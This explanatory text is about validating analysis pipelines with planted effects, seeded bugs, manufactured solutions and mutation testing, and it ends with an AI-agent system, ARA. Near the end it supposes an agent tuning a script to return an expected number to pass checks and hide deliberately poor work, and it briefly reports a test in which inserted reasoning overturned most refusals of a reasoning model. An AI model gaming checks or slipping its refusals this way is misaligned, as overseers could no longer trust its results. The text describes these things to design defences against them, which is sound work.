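Many sequence features are correlated, so features correlated with the five planted ones are also genuinely associated with the simulated labels. This means the planted run cannot show which extra discoveries are false, but the shuffled run can. Saveliev and colleagues note that an empty result is informative only if the program recovers a planted effect of similar size. Planting effects at one moderate strength does not show the weakest effect the program can detect, so a user who expects a weak effect would need to plant weaker effects too.

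### How many plants to recover

Suppose a pipeline recovers each plant with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it recovers all n of them is pⁿ. If it does recover them all, the experimenter can reject, at 95% confidence, any value of p for which pⁿ is below 0.05. The lower limit on the recovery rate is therefore

p = 0.05^(1/n)

and the number of plants needed to support a given rate is

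n = ln 0.05 / ln p

For a rate of 95%, n is 58.4, so the pipeline must recover 59 out of 59. For 90% it must recover 29 out of 29, and for 99% it must recover 299 out of 299. If the experimenter wants to allow for some misses, the number has to be larger from the start:

| Misses allowed | Plants needed to support 90% | Plants needed to support 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

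NASA uses the 29-specimen rule to test crack inspections of spaceflight hardware. Generazio explains in *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability* that the rule applies to cracks of similar size, and that engineers must separately check that larger cracks are easier to find. Some electrical probes can lose sensitivity to cracks longer than the area they sense. Likewise, 59 recoveries of a 10-point difference support a claim about 10-point differences. If the plants range from 5 to 40 points, the 95% applies to that particular mix of sizes.

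The same algebra gives an upper limit on false alarms. If each null run raises one with probability f, the chance of none in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no false alarms in 100 null runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula for this limit in small trials where no patient has a particular side effect. Drug safety researchers usually approximate the limit with the rule of three, f ≈ 3/n, where n is the number of patients or runs. The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is about 3, but it is too cautious for small samples. For 0 out of 7, it gives 43%, while the exact limit is 35%.

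Reblitz-Richardson ran into this case with GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Inserting reasoning that made a harmful request look innocent changed none of seven refusals. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gave a zero-width interval because every resample of seven zeros is seven zeros. In a later test that varied the strength of the inserted reasoning, the strongest version changed six of ten refusals.

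Zero false alarms in 100 null runs suggests that a test at the 5% level is too conservative, because a correct test has only a 0.6% chance of that result.

The number of crack-free sites needed also depends on the required confidence. Parker and colleagues recommend showing with only 50% confidence that an inspector's false-call rate is no more than 1%. That takes 69 crack-free sites with no false calls, instead of the 299 needed at 95% confidence. AFGROW recommends at least twice as many sites without cracks as with them when inspectors report only hits and misses.

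### When plants are not independent

The sample size in these formulas is the number of independent plants, which may be far smaller than the number of runs. AFGROW warns against inspecting the same cracks again to enlarge the sample. If an inspector misses one crack out of 29, inspecting all 29 again does not make a sample of 58, because the cracks that were easy to find the first time are still easy to find. The inspector needs new specimens with different cracks.

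Plants in machine learning can share a dataset, a set of prompts, a random seed or a base model. Suppose a pipeline recovers all 60 plants, ten in each of six datasets. If plants within a dataset tend to succeed or fail together, the 60 recoveries may give little more evidence than six independent ones, and six out of six only supports a recovery rate of at least 61%. Because every plant was recovered, the results cannot show how strong the dependence is, so it is safer to count datasets. In AuditBench, each set of tools had 896 runs but only 14 different planted behaviours, so the strength of a claim about new behaviours depends mainly on the 14.

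Null runs can share their data too. The two criteria in *Null Controls* rejected all 72 empty or wrong simplifications. If the 72 were independent, the false-alarm rate would be below about 4%. But they came from the same 24 artificial systems, and counting each system once raises that limit to about 12%.

### Fresh plants after tuning

If a pipeline misses its planted effects, the team will naturally adjust it and try again. After enough adjustments it will find them, but perhaps only because the team has fitted it to those particular plants. A threshold might suit their exact strength, or a filter might keep the rows that happen to contain them. Thompson and colleagues tuned and measured Kepler's vetting on the same signals, so it carries some of this risk.

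Tuning can also increase recoveries by allowing more false alarms. In the two-model example, the team could lower the cut-off for a significant difference from 1.96 standard errors to 1. The sound script would then find a planted 2-point difference 56% of the time instead of 20%, but it would also report a difference between identical models 32% of the time instead of 5%. The team therefore has to repeat the negative controls after any change, even one made only to improve recovery.

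The remedy is to keep some plants out of the tuning, as machine-learning researchers keep a test set out of training. The final plants should have new random seeds and positions, and their strengths should cover the range that matters for the real question. Tramèr and colleagues likewise kept the preliminary models in their canary audit out of the final count.

A team that keeps trying versions of a pipeline until one passes may pass by luck, even with new plants for every attempt. A pipeline with a true recovery rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance of finding all 29 of 29 planted effects. If a team tries ten such versions, each on its own 29 plants, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 38%. The team should choose a version first, then test it once on plants that played no part in the choice. If that version fails and the team changes it, they need a fresh set of plants for the next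 test.

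## Planting bugs to test the checks

A check that has never failed may be unable to fail. An experimenter can test this by putting a known bug, called a *seeded fault*, into a copy of the pipeline and seeing which checks fail. The faulty join in the two-model example would be a good seeded fault, because a pipeline with that bug can pass a test for significance and still fail a test of effect size. The checks must also pass on correct code, and the 2006 test of Bayesian software sometimes failed on it.

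Suppose a team trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones by a language model's activations. The team has three checks. With a known signal added to the activations for true statements, accuracy should be about 90%. With shuffled labels, it should be about 50%. The number of statements in the results should also match the number in the raw data. The team then seeds four faults, one at a time:

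| Seeded fault | Added signal | Shuffled labels | Row count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "true" and "false" in the scoring | 10%, caught | 50%, missed | Missed |
| Move every label down one row | About 50%, caught | 50%, missed | Missed |
| Copy the test statements into the training set | 90% or more, missed unless the check has an upper limit | Well above 50%, caught | Missed |
| Drop every statement about history | About 90%, missed | 50%, missed | Caught |

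A team with only the shuffled-label check would miss three of the four faults. The team also has to confirm that each fault had the intended effect. If the file lists all the true statements before the false ones, moving the labels down a row changes only two labels, so missing that fault doesn't mean a check is defective.

Sometimes a test exposes a problem and the person reading the output misses it. Poldrack simulated gene activity from a network with 70 known causal links, then ran a program that infers such links, with the false discovery rate set to 1%. The program reported 87 links, including all 70 real ones, so the other 17 (19.5% of the total) were false. The printed output included that percentage, but Poldrack describes the result as good, with only two false links. A script that stops the run when the rate exceeds a limit would have prevented the mistake.

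### Estimating how many bugs remain

Seeded faults can also give an estimate of how many real bugs the checks have missed. Suppose the checks find 15 of 20 seeded faults and, along the way, 6 real ones. If they find real bugs at the same rate, then

real bugs ≈ 6 × 20/15 = 8

so about two remain. The estimate is rough even when the assumption holds. Finding 15 of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 51% to 91%, which puts the number of real bugs between about 7 and 12.

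The assumption that real bugs are as easy to find as seeded ones often fails. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023), in *SATE VI Report*, tested it for the US standards agency NIST with tools that search source code for bugs without running it. The test program was an old version of Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. It had 49 known real bugs, and the team planted 26 more. Three of the 11 tools found nothing. The last column applies the formula to the other eight:

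| Tool | Planted bugs found (of 26) | Real bugs found (of 49) | Estimated number of real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3 | 5 | 43 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 42 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 29 |
| D | 8 | 5 | 16 |
| E | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| H | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| F | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Every estimate is too low, and someone relying on Tool F would have concluded that Wireshark had about two bugs. On average, the eight tools found 29% of the planted bugs and 9% of the real ones. If the checks in the earlier example also found real bugs a third as often as planted ones, the 6 real bugs they found would be out of 24, leaving 18 undetected.

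The planted bugs were simpler than the real ones. Delaitre and colleagues rated 10 of the 26 planted bugs as low in complexity, compared with 6 of the 49 real ones. Nine of the planted bugs were nearly impossible to find without running the program, which narrowed the gap. In another program, SQLite, ten planted bugs turned out to be of a different kind from the one intended.

Real bugs may be harder to find than planted bugs partly because people have already fixed the easy ones. Bugs are also easier to miss when they produce the result people expect. Researchers at Stanford University describe an error that inflated a value in the direction they expected. The code reviewer had concentrated on the main analysis script, but the error was in the preprocessing. A bug planted at random is as likely to contradict the team's hypothesis as to support it, so it may attract more suspicion. It therefore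 makes sense to plant some bugs that make the hoped-for result look stronger, and to put some in code that people rarely read.

### Choosing the answer before the equation

Programs that simulate fluids or heat solve differential equations approximately, on a grid of points. Most realistic problems have no known exact solution to compare with. The *method of manufactured solutions* gets round this by choosing an answer and working out which equation it solves. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, demonstrates it on Burgers' equation, a simple relative of the equations for fluid flow:

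∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − α ∂²u/∂x² = 0

1. Choose an answer, such as U = A + sin(B), where B = x − Ct. It does not solve the equation.
2. Put U into the left side. Instead of zero, this gives Q = −C cos(B) + (A + sin(B)) cos(B) + α sin(B).
3. Replace the zero on the right side with Q. The exact solution is now U.
4. Run the program on the new equation, with starting and boundary values taken from U, and measure the error.
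5. Repeat on finer grids.

On a fine enough grid, the error should be roughly proportional to Δᵖ, where Δ is the spacing between points and p is the method's order of accuracy. With a second-order method, halving the spacing should divide the error by four. If the error only halves, the code may have a bug. This test is very sensitive. Roache notes that using a first-order formula at a single boundary point may hardly change the size of the error but can reduce the order of the whole solution from two to one.

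The chosen answer need not be physically realistic, but it must make every term in the equation nonzero. If it is a sum of separate functions of t, x and y, its mixed derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y is zero, and the test cannot detect a bug in the code for that term. Roache mentions that some early accuracy claims for commercial fluid programs relied on flows so simple that the terms for the fluid carrying its own momentum were zero.

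In their 2000 Sandia National Labs report, *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Kambiz Salari and Patrick Knupp tested the method with planted bugs. Knupp put the bugs into a fluid-dynamics program that Salari had written and verified, and Salari tested the altered versions without knowing what had changed. According to Roache, there were 21 cases, including one with no bug as a placebo. The method caught all ten bugs that would have made the solution inaccurate, and several less serious ones.

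The method missed several mistakes that did not affect the order of accuracy. For example, a bug in the iterative equation solver might make it take more steps to reach the same answer. Roache considers such bugs efficiency problems, which the method was never meant to test. By the formula for perfect scores, catching ten out of ten mistakes supports a detection rate of at least 74% for mistakes like Knupp's.

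Some bugs that do affect accuracy can also get through. Mousseau, Krueger and Hassan (2019), in *Rigorous Code Verification*, point out that a test of the order of accuracy misses a bug whose error shrinks at the same rate as the method's own. The error might be three times too large on every grid and still fall by a factor of four each time the spacing halves. The planting can also fail. In one case Roache describes, the software that wrote the code for Q gave its constants too few digits, which spoiled the first round of tests.

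Passing the test shows that the program solves its equations, but not that the equations describe the world. The test is still worth running before comparing the program's results with experiments, because a bug can make a wrong model fit the data. Researchers who programmed the same model correctly could not then reproduce the fit.

### Seeding faults in neural network training

Software engineers automate fault seeding with *mutation testing*. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and counts how many of these *mutants* the tests detect. *DeepMutation* (2018) adapted the idea to neural networks but did not establish how closely its faults resembled those that people make.

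Later tools differ in when they introduce the fault. DeepCrime changes the training code or data and then trains a new network. Its developers derived its 24 kinds of change from 793 real faults, according to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024). These changes include mislabelling some examples, lowering the learning rate, removing an activation function and replacing the loss function. DeepCrime makes only one change at a time, whereas real faults often combine several. DeepMutation++ alters a trained network, for instance by adding noise to its weights or deleting a layer. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) notes that changes made after training do not come from real faults and are less sensitive to the quality of the test data.

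Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared both tools' mutants with 86 real faults. They made the mutants from the corrected version of each faulty program. The most common real faults involved settings such as the learning rate (34 faults), activation functions (33), loss functions (20) and the quality of the training data (20). Some faults belonged to more than one group.

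They trained the corrected, mutated and faulty versions five times each. A test input detects a fault if the corrected network classifies it correctly and the altered one does not. For each input, let m be the share of the five runs in which it detected the mutant, and f the share in which it detected the real fault. Ahmed and colleagues calculate

coupling = Σ min(m, f) / Σ m

overlap = Σ min(m, f) / Σ max(m, f)

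Suppose three inputs detect the mutant in 100%, 40% and 0% of runs, and the real fault in 60%, 40% and 100%. The coupling is 1.0/1.4, or 0.71, so inputs that detect the mutant mostly detect the real fault too. The overlap is 1.0/2.4, or 0.42, because the input that always detects the real fault never detects the mutant.

DeepCrime's mutants were more realistic, with higher median overlap than DeepMutation++'s for 64 of the 86 faults. But the median overlap for its different kinds of change was only about 0.15 to 0.25, though some mutants matched the real fault almost perfectly. Median coupling was mostly above 0.5. Low overlap is partly to be expected, because the comparison included every mutant of a program, and a mutant with a different loss function is unlikely to behave like a bug in the labels. Given the low median overlap, a high detection rate on mutants is weak evidence that a test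 set would detect any particular real fault.

### When training noise looks like a fault

Two networks trained with the same correct code make different mistakes. If each is right on 90% of inputs and their errors are unrelated, the first will be right and the second wrong on 9% of inputs (0.9 × 0.1), and these will appear to show a fault in the second network. Noise can also hide a real fault. With the 7.7-point swing in the Greek study, a bug that lowered the score by three points could easily have gone unnoticed in a single run.

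DeepCrime accounts for random variation between training runs by training each version several times and testing whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, detecting a three-point drop 80% of the time takes seven or eight runs of each version. The team should also include a "mutant" that is the correct code with new seeds, to measure how often the check raises a false alarm.

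More runs don't help if the score can't change. In two of the datasets that Ahmed and colleagues used, the networks had overfitted so severely that their accuracies no longer varied. DeepCrime discarded many mutants because it could not distinguish them from the original.

All this retraining is slow. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) cite a comparison on a small digit classifier in which DeepCrime took over 123 hours and DeepMutation++ took under 49 minutes. To save this time, they trained a network to predict how each DeepCrime fault would change a model's weights. On 12 real faults, its mutants were significantly more realistic than those of DeepMutation++, but not significantly more realistic than the control, random weight changes of the same size. With only 12 faults, the test may have been too weak to show a difference, so it is unclear how much of the realism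 comes from what the network learned.

### Checking pipelines that AI agents write

Known-answer tests can also be part of a system in which AI agents write the analysis. Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach (2026), in *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines*, present ARA, a system that turns a question about cause and effect into a working analysis script:

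1. One agent proposes a study plan and another criticises it, for at least two rounds.
2. ARA simulates a dataset with a known effect in which the plan's assumptions hold, and up to three more that each violate an assumption. It can also simulate data with no effect.
3. An agent writes the script without access to the true effects.
4. ARA checks that the script runs, and an auditing agent compares it with the plan.
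5. The script runs on the simulated data. It must recover the known effect and flag the planted violations.
6. If the script fails at any stage, another agent repairs it and the checks start again, for up to 12 iterations.

For example, a study might compare employment in a region that raised its minimum wage with employment in one that did not. The comparison assumes that employment in the two regions would otherwise have followed the same trend. A tester can violate this assumption by simulating data in which the regions have different trends from the start. The script should then warn that its estimate is unreliable.

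If no script passes within 12 iterations, ARA returns the last one, and the results below include these unapproved scripts. Girshovitz and colleagues tested ARA on 33 published studies with real data, asking each question once in detail and once vaguely. For comparison, they had Claude Opus 4.6, which also wrote ARA's scripts, write a single script without any checks.

| Outcome | Detailed question, single script | Detailed question, ARA | Vague question, single script | Vague question, ARA |
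|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval on the wrong side of zero | 0 of 33 | 0 of 33 | 1 of 33 | 0 of 33 |
| No confidence interval | 7 of 33 | 11 of 33 | 5 of 33 | 13 of 33 |
| Script failed outright | 7 of 33 | 9 of 33 | 5 of 33 | 11 of 33 |
| Average cost | $0.15 | $12.83 | $0.14 | $11.94 |

ARA's estimates were closer to the published ones than the single script's when the question was detailed, with an average error of 30% versus 39%, but further away when it was vague. In some runs, the auditor enforced requirements from the plan, which made the script more faithful to the plan but made it harder to reach an estimate like the published one within 12 iterations.

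Some intervals were missing because ARA withheld a causal estimate when the data lacked something the method needed, such as a record of who had received the treatment. Withholding the estimate may be right in those cases, even though the benchmark counts it as a failure. But other intervals were missing because the script broke, and someone has to review ARA's warnings by hand to tell whether they are justified. One wrong sign in 33 cases is also too little evidence to show that the checks prevent such errors.

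The benefit of the simulated data is particularly unclear. Outright failures on detailed questions fell from 14 to 9 after the audit and stayed at 9 after the simulated-data stage. On vague questions, they fell from 19 to 12, then to 11. The simulated-data stage is not mainly meant to reduce these failures. But the study does not report results for approved and unapproved scripts separately, so it is unclear whether passing the simulated tests predicts a better answer on real data. Planting bugs in finished scripts would test the checks more directly. The same model wrote the simulated data and the scripts, so the tests could miss a misunderstanding that affected both.

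ARA hides the true effects from the agents that write and repair the code. Otherwise an agent could adjust a script to return the expected number and pass, which would also let it hide deliberately poor work. The precaution is useful with people too. Poldrack recommends that a different team member make the simulated data, and he has sometimes given students the real data only after their code worked on his simulations.
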